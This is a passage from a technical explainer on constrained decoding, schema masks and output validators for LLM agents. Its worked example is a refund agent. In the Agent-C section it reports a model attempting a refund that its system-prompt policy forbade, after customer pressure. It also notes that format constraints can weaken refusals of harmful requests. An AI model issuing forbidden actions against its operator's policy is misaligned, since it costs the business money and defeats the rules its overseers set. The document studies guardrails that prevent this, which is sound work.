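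Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, measured how much of the language the engines cover. They collected 9,558 schemas that people had written for real uses, such as function calls, the settings of server software and a newspaper's publishing system. They distinguish three kinds of coverage:

- Declared coverage: the engine accepts the schema without an error.
- Empirical coverage: the output in the experiment satisfies the schema.
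- True coverage: the mask permits exactly the outputs that the schema permits. Nobody can measure this by sampling, because a schema usually has infinitely many valid outputs.

The open-source engines ran with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, which generated one reply per schema. The time limits were 40 seconds to compile the grammar and 40 seconds to generate the reply. A separate program then checked each reply. OpenAI's service ran on the company's own model, so its figures are not directly comparable. The table gives empirical coverage in percent.

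| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 90 | 65 | 38 | 13 |
| Guidance | 96 | 86 | 69 | 41 |
| llama.cpp | 95 | 75 | 57 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 93 | 79 | 52 | 28 |
| Outlines | 95 | 59 | 29 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 29 | 12 | 9 |

OpenAI's figures are low because its service restricts which schemas it accepts. It accepted only 9% of the largest schemas, but its output satisfied all of those. XGrammar accepted 69% of the same set, and its output satisfied 41% of the schemas it accepted. Not every failure in these counts is an invalid reply. Outlines, for example, failed mostly because it timed out.

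How an engine fails matters more for safety than how often it fails. Geng and colleagues call an engine over-constrained if it blocks valid outputs and under-constrained if it lets invalid ones through. They tested for both errors with the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of feature. XGrammar failed to compile a schema in 3 categories but let invalid JSON through in 38. Guidance failed to compile a schema in 25 categories and let invalid JSON through in 1.

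I would not read that as a win for XGrammar's flexibility.

A compile error stops the developer before the product generates any output, but a mask that omits part of a rule without warning appears to work. Developers who rely on a schema for safety should therefore also check the finished reply with an ordinary schema validator.

These figures date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since. At the time, Outlines often took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process limits on list length. Linzhang Li and colleagues have since built a compact way to handle such limits into XGrammar-2.

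Newer tests of commercial services still show large gaps. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on extracting data from 35 documents. With the schema in the prompt, 51% of the replies were valid, compared with 37% when the providers enforced the schema. Much of the drop came from rejected schemas. Every provider rejected the résumé schema, which had produced 62% valid replies from a prompt alone. Anthropic's service also didn't allow recursive schemas, so it would have rejected the retailer's bundles within bundles, although a pushdown automaton handles them easily.

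*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested enforcement on 115 tasks based on audio. Enforcement raised the share of replies that passed the benchmark's JSON check from 86% to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered it from 87% to 81% for GPT-5.4. A complete mask would have produced 100% if every reply had enough tokens to finish.

### Meaning that a program can compute from the text

Program code has many rules about meaning that can be checked from the text alone. In tests by Mündler and colleagues, 94% of the errors that stopped generated code from compiling were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that expects text. The other 6% were syntax errors. A context-free grammar can't in general express type rules, because whether a name is valid depends on what the program declared earlier.

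The type-constrained decoder tracks declarations as the model writes. In one TypeScript example, the variable `num` holds a number and the model has written `parseInt(num`, but `parseInt` takes text. A grammar would allow a comma and the next argument, which would leave a type error. The type-constrained decoder instead searches for operations that turn a number into text. It finds `.toString()`, so it allows that continuation and blocks the comma.

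The search is too slow to run on the whole vocabulary at every step, so the decoder checks only the tokens it draws. The first draw passes in 99.4% of cases. Across six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, compile errors fell by 75% on one set of short programming problems and by 52% on another. Eliminating syntax errors alone would have reduced compile errors by only 9% and 5%. The median time per problem rose by 39% and 52%, respectively.

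The prototype covers only part of TypeScript, so the team kept any program that compiled when generated without constraints and used the constrained decoder to redo the rest. Many of the remaining errors came from programs that the model never finished writing. In one case, the decoder stopped CodeLlama 34B from calling a sorting function on a number. The model wrote `.toString` instead and kept chaining valid text operations until it reached its output limit.

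Enforcing type rules required a purpose-built decoder. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general method, for which the developer supplies a grammar and a set of functions called pruners. The method reduces the problem to realizability, a question from research on automatic programming about whether a given set of programs contains at least one that meets the specification.

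Their example asks for a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. Suppose the model has written "1+2".

1. ChopChop lists the ways to read the unfinished text. The "2" may be a complete number or the start of a longer one, such as 221.
2. It builds a finite description of all the programs that could begin this way, even though there are infinitely many.
3. One pruner removes every program that contains an even number, and another removes every program with an odd total.
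4. ChopChop checks whether any program is left.

After "1+2", some valid completions remain, such as "1+221". If the next token is "+", however, the 2 is complete and every completion contains an even number. The pruners remove them all, so ChopChop blocks the "+".

Step 4 can't always give an exact answer because realizability is undecidable in general. No algorithm can settle every case, even when checking a single finished program is easy, so pruners may approximate. Nagy and colleagues used the method to enforce type safety and equivalence to a reference program, and report that it met those constraints more often than unconstrained models or syntax-only masks.

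### Rules that need outside data

No fixed grammar can express Rule B, the cap on refunds, because the same text can be valid for one order and invalid for another. For example, a $40.00 refund is allowed if the headphones cost $40.00 but not if they cost $39.99.

A developer can get around this by looking up the order before the model replies. Once the program knows that the customer paid $40.00, the rule for the amount field becomes a regular expression:

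`([0-9]|[1-3][0-9])\.[0-9]{2}|40\.00`

The first part matches amounts from 0.00 to 39.99, and the second adds 40.00. The mask must also fix the order number, or the model could attach the amount to a cheaper order. Together, these constraints guarantee Rule B, but only relative to the price the program looked up. If another process refunds the same order after the lookup, the grammar is out of date.

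*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that consults the data during generation instead. Agent-C controls tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to look up orders or issue refunds. The developer writes rules about the order of calls and the state of the database, such as "confirm the customer's identity before reading an order". When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, then checks the updated record against the rules. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C backs up and has the model generate another, until one complies or the retries run out.

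In one test case, which resembles the refund agent's work, a customer who paid by credit card asks for a refund on PayPal and threatens to complain if the agent declines. The store's policy on payment methods, the same as in the *LedgerAgent* case, forbids the refund. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it even though the policy was in its system prompt. With Agent-C, it declined and passed the case to a person.

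In tests on retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed within policy from 71.8% to 75.2%. For GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within policy rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Open models gained more, since they complied only 38% of the time on average without any guardrail.

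The 100% result has two limitations. OpenAI and Anthropic do not reveal the probabilities of every token, so with their models Agent-C can only reject a whole call and ask again, which is closer to an output validator than to a mask. The refund rule, as printed, is also looser than the policy. It accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", while the policy requires a gift card that the customer already has. A refund to a stranger's gift card would therefore pass unless something else checks who owns the card.

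### Masks for robots

The same problem is harder for robots. Adding a token to a text has a certain result, but a robot's position after it moves depends on the floor, the furniture and its own motors.

*Meta-Ctrl* (2026) applies masks to written robot plans, with one level for syntax and another for rules about actions. On a test of household tasks, this helped Llama 3 8B outperform every model on the leaderboard, including one eight times its size.

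In *SafeDec*, Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025) mask a robot's movements directly. Their rules are in signal temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "never enter this area" or "stay out of room 2 until you have visited room 1". For each possible action, a simple model of the robot's motion predicts its next position. The hard version of SafeDec sets an action's probability to zero if the predicted position would break a rule. Kapoor and colleagues claim a provable guarantee only "under assumed dynamics", that is, if the robot moves as the model predicts.

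Kapoor and colleagues also offer a soft version, which makes risky actions less likely but never impossible. If the prediction is slightly wrong, a ban might remove a safe action, while the soft version still lets the robot take it. However, the soft version lacks the hard guarantee. They tested SafeDec with three navigation models in 200 simulated environments.

An action can satisfy every rule and still leave a robot with no safe way to finish its task. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) calls this a safe dead end. In one of the paper's simulations, a robot has to find an apple. Without a safety method, it fails and incurs a safety cost of 23. With SafeDec's soft version, it stops early without the apple, at a cost of 3. With the paper's method, which estimates which actions leave a safe way to finish, it reaches the apple at a cost of 11.

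Across six settings, the method cut the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unmodified robot's. It offers no hard guarantee, because it intervenes only when an alarm goes off and never examines a dead end that the alarm misses.

### Rules with no formal definition

Rule C forbids abuse and the disclosure of other customers' data. A program could forbid every customer address in the retailer's database, similar to Rule B, but the model could still write an address in a different form or describe the house on the corner. Banning every customer's name would also block ordinary words, because some customers are called Rose or Grant. For abuse, there is no database to use, and nobody can write down the set L of messages that are not abusive, which is needed to compute a mask.

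Even with a perfect definition, prefix feasibility would help little. The unfinished message "The other customer's address is" can still end with "something we cannot share", so the mask has to allow it and keep allowing tokens until the address itself begins to appear. A developer could use a classifier to score the partial text at every step and block tokens that score poorly. The guarantee would then be only as good as the classifier, and the same limit applies to a validator that checks the finished message.

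Masking fails on Rule D, which limits the share of cases passed to staff, for a different reason. A program could track that share and remove "escalate" from the allowed actions once it reaches 10%. The limit would hold, but the next customer who needs a person would get a refund or a refusal instead.

### A schema with no way to decline

Models learn in training to refuse some requests, usually starting with something like "I'm sorry". Under Rule A, the mask removes that opening just as it removes "Sure". The model has to begin a JSON object and fill in every required field, so it can refuse only if the schema has a place for a refusal.

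Suppose a model chooses among "refund", "refuse" and "escalate", and for a suspicious request it gives them probabilities of 0.06, 0.90 and 0.04. If the developer leaves "refuse" off the list of allowed actions, the mask removes it and the remaining probabilities are divided by their sum, 0.10. The agent then issues a refund 60% of the time instead of 6%, even though every reply is valid under the grammar.

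Missing information causes the same problem. *ExtractBench* notes that a model working from a prompt can skip a field or write null when it has no answer, while a mask makes it fill in every required field. If the amount must be a number, the agent has to produce one even if it hasn't found the order.

Researchers have found that format constraints can weaken models' refusals of harmful requests. Providers handle some refusals outside the schema. OpenAI's documentation describes a separate refusal field in the response, which a program can check before it reads the data. Anthropic's service marks a refusal with a dedicated stop reason, and the text may then not match the schema. A program that assumes every successful response fits the schema can therefore fail when the model refuses.

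These fields are for requests that the model declines on safety grounds. They don't cover a customer who is outside the 30-day return period. A developer who runs an open model under Outlines also has to provide any refusal signal. In these cases, the schema needs a "refuse" action and an amount that can be null. The mask then allows a refusal, and the model's probabilities determine whether the customer gets one.

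## How masking changes the model's answers

If a developer leaves "refuse" off the list of actions, the mask makes the model issue refunds it would otherwise have refused. Even when the list is complete, masking can change the relative probabilities that the model gave to valid replies, though this effect is weaker. It is called distribution distortion, and it happens because the mask checks whether a valid ending exists after each token, but not how likely the model is to write one.

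### Two distributions over valid replies

Let P(y) be the probability that the model, without a mask, writes the complete output y, and let L be the set of valid outputs. If the invalid outputs disappeared and the valid ones kept their relative probabilities, each valid output would have the probability

P(y | L) = P(y) / P(L)

where P(L) is the total probability of all valid outputs. This is the model's distribution conditioned on the grammar, and it divides every valid output by the same number. A mask divides at each step instead. If Zₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t on the way to y, and y is T tokens long, the masked model produces y with probability

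M(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

These divisors differ from one output to another. An output gains most when the model kept favouring invalid tokens on the way to it.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, illustrate the problem with a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string that starts with 1, which makes 17 strings. Their imaginary model writes five digits and gives 0 and 1 equal probability each time, so each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32. Conditioned on the grammar, each valid string should have a probability of 1/17. Under a mask, something else happens:

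1. Both digits are allowed at the first step, so the model writes 0 half the time.
2. After a 0, the only valid string left is 00000. The mask removes the 1 at each of the next four steps, which raises the probability of each 0 from 1/2 to 1.
3. The masked model therefore produces 00000 with probability 1/2. The other 16 strings share the remaining half, at 1/32 each.

The formula gives the same result. For 00000, Z is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at the other four, so the product is 1/16, and 1/32 divided by 1/16 is 1/2. The mask removes nothing for the other 16 strings, so each keeps its probability of 1/32. All 17 strings were equally likely before masking, but 00000 is now 16 times as likely as any other.

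The example comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which first formalized the problem for grammars. When prompted for a binary string ending in 1, Mixtral, an open model, produced one about 90% of the time. Under a mask for this grammar, it did so only 30% of the time, because the mask often forced it to output 00000.

The refund agent can get stuck in the same way. Suppose a customer requests a refund for an ineligible order, and the schema allows "refund", "refuse" and "escalate", but the prompt doesn't list these options. Without a mask, the model would write "refund_denied" with probability 0.60, "refuse" with 0.30 and "refund" with 0.10 (the numbers are invented). If "refund" and "refuse" are single tokens, "refund" has a probability of 0.70 as the next token, since two of the three answers begin with it. The mask allows that token, then blocks "_denied"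 and leaves only the closing quotation mark. The agent therefore issues a refund 70% of the time, compared with 25% if "refund" and "refuse" kept their original proportions.

### The ideal correction

The mask lacks one number for each token, which Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, call future validity. Written Φ(xv), it is the probability that the model, after the text x and the token v, would go on to finish a valid output without any mask. By Bayes' rule, the probability of v given that the whole output is valid equals its ordinary probability times Φ(xv), divided by the probability of a valid ending from x. That last number is the same for every v, so the ideal next-token distribution is

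p*(v | x) = p(v | x) Φ(xv) / Σᵤ p(u | x) Φ(xu)

with the sum running over the allowed tokens. In the binary example, Φ is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1. The products are 1/32 and 16/32, which rescale to 1/17 and 16/17, as they should. For the refund agent, Φ is 1/7 after "refund" and 1 after "refuse", assuming the model always completes the rest of the reply correctly.

Masking amounts to setting Φ to 1 for every allowed token. Nie and colleagues prove that this is exact only if all allowed tokens have the same future validity. Simple patterns often nearly meet this condition, but nested structures and short lists of permitted values often don't.

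The team measured the gap as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the binary example it is 0.44. For Qwen3-8B, an open model, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs. It reached 0.996 on nested parentheses, in a test where the unmasked model had about a one in ten million chance of writing a valid string.

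Many servers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. This normally leaves the large model's distribution unchanged. Nie and colleagues show that, when a mask is applied, speculative decoding reproduces the distribution as distorted by the mask.

Computing Φ exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and their number usually grows exponentially with length. For a simple probabilistic grammar, software can compute this sum efficiently by reusing partial results. Park and colleagues explain that this fails for a language model because each token's probability depends on all the text before it, so a sum computed for one beginning can't be reused for another. Nie and colleagues prove that the calculation is #P-hard for context-free grammars in general, even for a model that ignores context.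 #P-hard means at least as hard as a large family of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

Small formats are an exception because all their valid strings can be listed. Nie and colleagues did this for formats with up to 2,000 valid strings and removed the distortion almost completely. The refund agent has only three actions, but its reply also contains a free-text message, and formats with long free text need an approximation.

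Another exact method is rejection sampling, which runs the model without a mask and discards invalid outputs until a valid one appears. This takes 1/P(L) attempts on average, which is about two in the binary example and ten million for the parentheses.

### Approximating the correction

Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, the first sampler that provably converges to the conditioned distribution. It begins as ordinary masking, with every Φ set to 1. After each output, it works backward through the text and lowers its estimates to account for the tokens that the mask removed. In the binary example, sampling 00000 once lowers the estimate for a first 0 from 1 to 1/16, and every later draw is correct. The estimates never fall below the true values, and they approach them as samples accumulate.

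Park and colleagues tested ASAp with Mistral-7B, drawing 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems, and on some problems the distribution had barely improved by the end. The effect on correctness was mixed. On a task that asked for a short program to combine names, 1,588 of ASAp's samples were correct, compared with 12 under plain masking. On another task, turning full names into initials, plain masking produced 363 correct samples to ASAp's 69, because its bias happened to favour the most likely answer. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes ASAp as impractical, since it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge, and proposes a different sampling method.

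Sequential Monte Carlo avoids the long warm-up by working on several partial outputs at once. In the version that Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe, each partial output carries a weight, and the software repeats three operations:

1. It extends every partial output by one token, under the mask.
2. It multiplies each weight by Zₜ, the share of probability that the mask left at that step.
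3. It redraws the set in proportion to the weights, so that promising texts are copied and poor ones tend to drop out.

Suppose ten outputs are started for the binary task, five beginning with 0 and five with 1. Without any redrawing, the weight of each output beginning with 0 would fall to 1/16 by the end, while the others would stay at 1, so the first group would have 1/17 of the total weight. With few outputs the real proportions will vary, and the approximation improves as the number grows.

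The second operation can also include checks too slow to run on the whole vocabulary, such as executing unfinished code. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B and ten parallel outputs, 53.1% of database queries were correct without a mask, 55.9% with one, and 59.7% once the weights corrected for the distortion. The slow checks and the redrawing helped more on several other tasks. Loula and colleagues conclude that the bias from masking may be fairly mild for this sort of work.

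SHIM, the method in *The Parser Already Knows*, learns the correction in advance. For each grammar, it collects 1,000 outputs from the unmasked model and labels each one as valid or invalid. It then trains a small predictor to estimate Φ from the candidate token and the parser and lexer states, which masking software already tracks. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of the estimate to each allowed token's score. It never restores a forbidden token, so masking still guarantees valid form.

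Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. They measured the distance from the conditioned distribution as KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The averages were:

| Method | KL divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with Syncode | 0.16 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.35 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
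| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

SHIM's divergence is a fifth to a quarter of masking's, and SHIM takes at most 1.25 times as long. The simpler version of SHIM was faster than masking, probably because it produced shorter outputs. The limit of 100 samples put ASAp at a disadvantage, although ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single output on a full SQL grammar. SHIM's results on SQL were mixed, and it did worse than plain masking on one of the four queries.

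The experiment did not measure whether the answers were correct. SHIM also needs some valid outputs from the unmasked model, and its predictor would have very little to learn from if the model almost never produced one.

ASAp, sequential Monte Carlo and SHIM are all designed to approximate the conditioned distribution, which isn't always what a developer wants. Suppose the retailer requires every refusal to include a reason code from a fixed list. The model outputs "refuse" 60% of the time and "refund" 40% of the time. Without a mask, 90% of its refunds would be valid but only 30% of its refusals, because it tends to give reasons in its own words. Masking keeps the refusal rate at 60%. Sampling from the conditioned distribution would cut it to 33%, only because refusals are harder to format.

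*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains the model itself, aiming for good answers rather than a particular distribution. The paper gives the example of a model that would otherwise write "great" or "huge", both of which the grammar forbids. Among the remaining words, "real" scores slightly higher than the others, and the model writes "real disaster" where "major success" was correct.

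For each training input, the model samples three outputs under the mask, and beam search supplies a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output by how likely it is given the input and by how well the input could be reconstructed from it. Training then raises the probability of outputs that score above the rest of their group, without requiring anyone to supply correct answers.

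Across three tasks and three Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, GrammarRL beat masking by an average of 9.8 points when both always chose the most likely allowed token. On translating English into written labels for signs, the smallest model's score rose from 0.342 with masking to 0.570 with GrammarRL. On finding names in text, the largest model's score rose from 0.752 to 0.787, but beam search without training reached 0.857. Both of the scores used in training are needed, since training only on how well the input could be reconstructed lowered the largest model's result on names from 0.752 to 0.597.

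Tuccio and colleagues also tried sequential Monte Carlo with the smallest model. It used about ten times as much computation during generation and roughly matched GrammarRL on names, but scored 0.236 on the sign task, below plain masking. GrammarRL does its extra computation during training, which must be repeated for each new grammar. A retailer that often changes its schema would have to retrain each time, and couldn't use the method on a model whose weights it can't modify.

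### The dispute over format and reasoning

Distribution distortion changes the relative probabilities of valid outputs. Developers also have the broader worry that a model reasons less well when it has to answer in JSON.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) brought this worry to wide attention in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on school mathematics, on tracking objects as people swap them, and on joining the last letters of several names. The models answered in ordinary prose, in a format described in the prompt, in a provider's JSON mode, or in prose that they then converted to the required format. Reasoning scores generally fell as the format got stricter, but converting a prose answer afterwards barely lowered them. Classification scores rose with stricter formats in several cases. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash got much better at choosing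 among 49 diseases in JSON mode.

.txt, the company that makes Outlines, published a reply in November 2024. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the prose and JSON tests had used different prompts. One of the JSON prompts told Llama to use "the tool", but didn't say which tool and never mentioned JSON. Kurt wrote a new prompt with the exact format and a worked example, and ran Llama 3 8B again:

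| Task | Without structure | With structure |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking objects | 41% | 44% |

The company .txt sells this kind of software, and the gains are small, since four points on the last-letter test is only six of its 150 questions. But the criticism of the prompts is sound, so the 2024 comparison cannot show what a mask does by itself. Tam and colleagues also tested OpenAI's schema enforcement, which does use constrained decoding, and found much smaller effects. GPT-4o mini fell from 94.6% to 91.7% on school mathematics and rose from 83.1% to 86.1% on last letters.

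### The schema, the prompt and the mask

Some of the damage in 2024 came from field order. Tam and colleagues looked into GPT-3.5 Turbo's poor score on the last-letter task and found that every JSON-mode reply put the answer before the reasoning. A model generates text from left to right, so reasoning after the answer cannot improve it. Rule A has the same defect. Its first field is the action, so the agent has no space in the reply to check the order date or the payment method before it decides.

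The usual remedy is to let the model reason first. In 2025, Banerjee and colleagues introduced CRANE, which leaves the reasoning unconstrained and applies the constraint to the answer. They also proved that a model can compute less when its grammar allows only finitely many outputs and leaves no room for reasoning. Other developers put a reasoning field at the start of the JSON, or use one call to solve the problem and another to format the result.

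In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that having a model answer first and format afterwards recovers most of the lost accuracy. This also helps with writing tasks. Qwen3-8B's quality score fell by 13.7 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, a typesetting language, but by 6.1 points when it wrote in prose and then converted the text.

Asking for a format can lower a model's accuracy even without a mask and even when the model has space to reason. Lee and colleagues compared free answers, answers to a prompt that asked for a format, and answers to the same prompt with a mask. Across six open models, the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask by 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant change, 36 showed it with the prompt alone.

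The size of this loss depends on the model and on how hard the task is. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every format, while a smaller Claude Haiku model lost 36 points with JSON on the same task. Haiku scored 80.7% with a prose prompt containing the same information, so the length of the instructions did not cause the drop. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, also fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder problems from competition mathematics. In Lee and colleagues' tests, three recent commercial models lost almost nothing when asked to use a format, and some of their scores rose.

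The evidence on the mask itself conflicts. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that a mask on the final answer cannot make a correct answer less likely if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the grammar permits that answer. In the formula for M(y), every Z is at most 1, so dividing by the Zs cannot lower the probability of a valid output.

This is compatible with distribution distortion, because the theorem compares masked output with unmasked output, while distortion is a departure from the conditioned distribution. In the binary example, 10101 has a probability of 1/32 with or without the mask, but its probability in the conditioned distribution is 1/17.

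The paper's experiments on 11 open models mostly agree with the theorem. On the last-letter task, with the same reasoning and a plain-text answer, a mask raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 60.7% to 66.1% and the newer Qwen3.5-9B's from 86.8% to 89.9%. The most consistent gains came from masks that also ruled out impossible answers, such as those of the wrong type or length.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its tests, the mask caused most of the accuracy loss, lowering accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a noisy figure) and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The effect of asking for JSON without the mask ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 3.4.

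The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it holds the reasoning fixed. A mask that also covers the reasoning can change it, and Nguyen and colleagues say the effect could then be positive or negative. Unlike Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.1 8B has no mode for reasoning before the masked part begins, which may be why it lost so much more.

Masking can also sharply lower scores for particular combinations of model and format. In Lee and colleagues' mathematics test, GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.2 points with enforced JSON but lost 59.4 with enforced XML. It lost only 2.7 when the prompt asked for XML without enforcement.

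### When a valid refund is a worse decision

Accuracy figures treat all wrong answers alike, but for the refund agent they have different consequences. In the invented example with "refund_denied", a refusal is the right decision. The table shows what the retailer's software receives:

| Reply | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| "refuse" | 30% | 30% |
| "refund" | 10% | 70% |
| "refund_denied", which is invalid | 60% | 0% |

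The theorem holds, since the correct valid answer is exactly as likely as before. But without the mask, the software would reject 60% of the replies, and no money would leave the account. The mask turns those replies into refunds that pass every format check. If the customer paid $40 and the refund is for $40, it also satisfies Rule B. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which studies small models, identifies "wrong answer, valid schema" as the main concern.

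The experiments on format used mathematics, science, logic, classification and writing tasks, so they don't measure how often a mask would make a refund decision wrong. A retailer would have to measure that on its own cases, with and without the mask, and count wrongful refunds separately from other errors. *Inference for Reasoning Models* likewise recommends comparing accuracy on the intended model before enforcing a schema.

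Some precautions take little work. The developer can list the three actions exactly in the prompt, which should move most of the probability from "refund_denied" to "refuse". The developer can also rename the actions "approve" and "decline", so that a denial is less likely to begin with the same token as a payment. If the model doesn't reason before it replies, the developer can add a reasoning field before the action. The software should remove that field before the customer sees the reply, because it may mention internal notes or other people's data.

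A developer who runs the model can also use Zₜ, which the decoder already calculates at every step, as a warning. In the example, the mask removes "_denied" after "refund", leaving only 14% of the probability. A low Zₜ is harmless at the start of a reply, where the mask may only be removing "Sure". In the middle of the action field, it suggests that the model was about to write something else, so the software could hold the payment and pass the case to a person. Each such case would count towards the 10% limit in Rule D.

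## How output validators check, repair and block

If the refund agent runs without a mask and writes "refund_denied", an output validator can reject that reply before any money moves. The application then has to repair the reply, get another or continue without one.

### The validator loop

Most validators run inside a loop like this:

1. The application receives the model's output, whole or in chunks.
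2. It runs each check on the part of the output that the check covers, such as one field.
3. If every check passes, it releases the output.
4. If a check fails, it does what the developer has chosen for that check. It can repair the output with ordinary code, reask the model (call it again with a message about what was wrong) or block the output. It can also log the failure and release the output anyway.
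5. After a repair or a reask, it goes back to step 2 with the new text, until everything passes or the retries run out.

The developer also has to choose what happens when the retries run out. A fail-closed system releases no output, so somebody has to deal with the customer another way.

An application that resends the same prompt and discards invalid replies is doing rejection sampling, which preserves the relative probabilities of the valid replies. A reask adds an error message to the prompt, which changes the distribution of replies. This usually helps. If the message lists the three permitted actions, for example, the model will probably replace "refund_denied" with "refuse". But the message can also push the model towards a wrong answer. If the only error reported is that the refund exceeded the $40 the customer paid, the model may offer exactly $40, even if the customer was not eligible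 for a refund.

### Exact checks and learned checks

Some checks are ordinary programs. A schema validator, a regular expression or a database lookup gives the same result every time, and a developer can read the code to see what it accepts. Others rely on a trained model, either a classifier that scores the text or a language model that acts as a judge. The Guardrails AI catalogue of ready-made validators uses the label "Rule" for one that looks for passwords and API keys by their typical patterns, "ML" for one that detects sensitive topics, and "LLM" for one that judges whether a summary covers the main topics of its source.

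NVIDIA's *Output Rails*, a tutorial for NeMo Guardrails, applies both kinds of check to the same message from a bot that answers company employees' questions. One check sends the message and a list of company rules to a language model, which judges whether to block it. The other searches the message for the word "proprietary". When a user asks for a sentence containing that word, the bot writes that the company's proprietary information must stay confidential. The first check allows this message, but the word search blocks it.

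Both checks worked as specified. The rules in the judge's prompt cover abusive, explicit and harmful content, and the sentence has none. The word search blocked the sentence even though it reveals no secret, and the same search would pass a message that described the secret technology in detail without using the word. An exact check applies only the definition in its code, which is usually a poor substitute for a rule about meaning.

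A learned check can also be repeatable without being accurate. Rebedea and colleagues, who introduced NeMo Guardrails, run their checks at a temperature of 0. This removes most of the randomness from the verdict, but a model that misclassifies a message will probably make the same mistake on that message again.

To apply Rule C, the judge also needs the customer's record, which the developer has to supply. NVIDIA's example prompt contains only the company's rules and the bot's message, so a judge given a prompt like that could not determine whether an address in the message belongs to the customer who will read it. Guardrails AI lets the application pass extra data to a validator as metadata at the time of the check.

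NeMo Guardrails includes two learned checks that compare the bot's answer with other text. For fact-checking, Rebedea and colleagues give a model the answer and some evidence, and ask it whether the evidence supports the answer. The refund agent could use this to compare its message with the order record. When there is no evidence to consult, the second check samples several answers to the same question and has a model judge whether they agree. The theory is that invented facts will vary between samples, so this check would miss a mistake that the model makes consistently.

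### Guardrails AI and its failure actions

In Guardrails AI, a validator is code that takes a value and returns a pass or a fail. According to the *Validator* reference page, a fail comes with an error message and can include a repaired value and the positions of the offending text. The developer picks a failure action for each validator with the `on_fail` setting.

Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* applies each action to the same example. The validator searches for two swear words, including "damn", and the model has written "damn you!".

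| Failure action | What the application gets |
|---|---|
| reask | A new answer, written after the model receives the error message |
| fix | "you!", with the swear word deleted |
| filter | Nothing, or in structured data, every field except the one that failed |
| refrain | Nothing |
| noop | "damn you!", with the failure recorded in the log |
| exception | An error that the application has to handle |
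| fix_reask | "you!" if it passes a second check, otherwise a new answer |

Developers can also write a function of their own to handle failures.

This 10-line validator is only a teaching example, but it shows several ways a validator can fail. Its search is case-sensitive, so "Damn you!" passes. It matches parts of words, so "damning evidence" fails, and `fix` turns it into "ing evidence". Deleting a word can also create a new violation, since removing "damn" from "dadamnmn you!" leaves "damn you!". Under `fix`, the application would receive that text, because only `fix_reask` checks the repaired version.

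The reask message also has a bug. The code deletes the swear words before it composes the message, so the model would be sent a message that " you!" contains toxic language, which would do little to help it correct the output. The documentation shows the message with the original text. Developers who rely on reasks should read the messages their validators actually send.

A reask can produce a useless answer even when the validator's message is clear. In Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, a developer asks GPT-4o mini to make up a person and an email address, while a validator rejects personal data. After one reask, the model returns an introduction to a fictional person that passes the check but has placeholders where the name and email address should be.

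That guide is also out of date about the default action. A comment in its code says that a validator without an `on_fail` setting defaults to noop, which logs each violation but still releases the output. This was true of early versions, but Guardrails AI changed the default to exception in version 0.6. Under noop, a failed check looked the same as a passed one unless the developer checked for it, so new users could not tell whether their validators were working. Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.11.0* (2026) lists no further change to the default. Setting `on_fail` explicitly is still safer, since an application pinned to an old version would have the old default.

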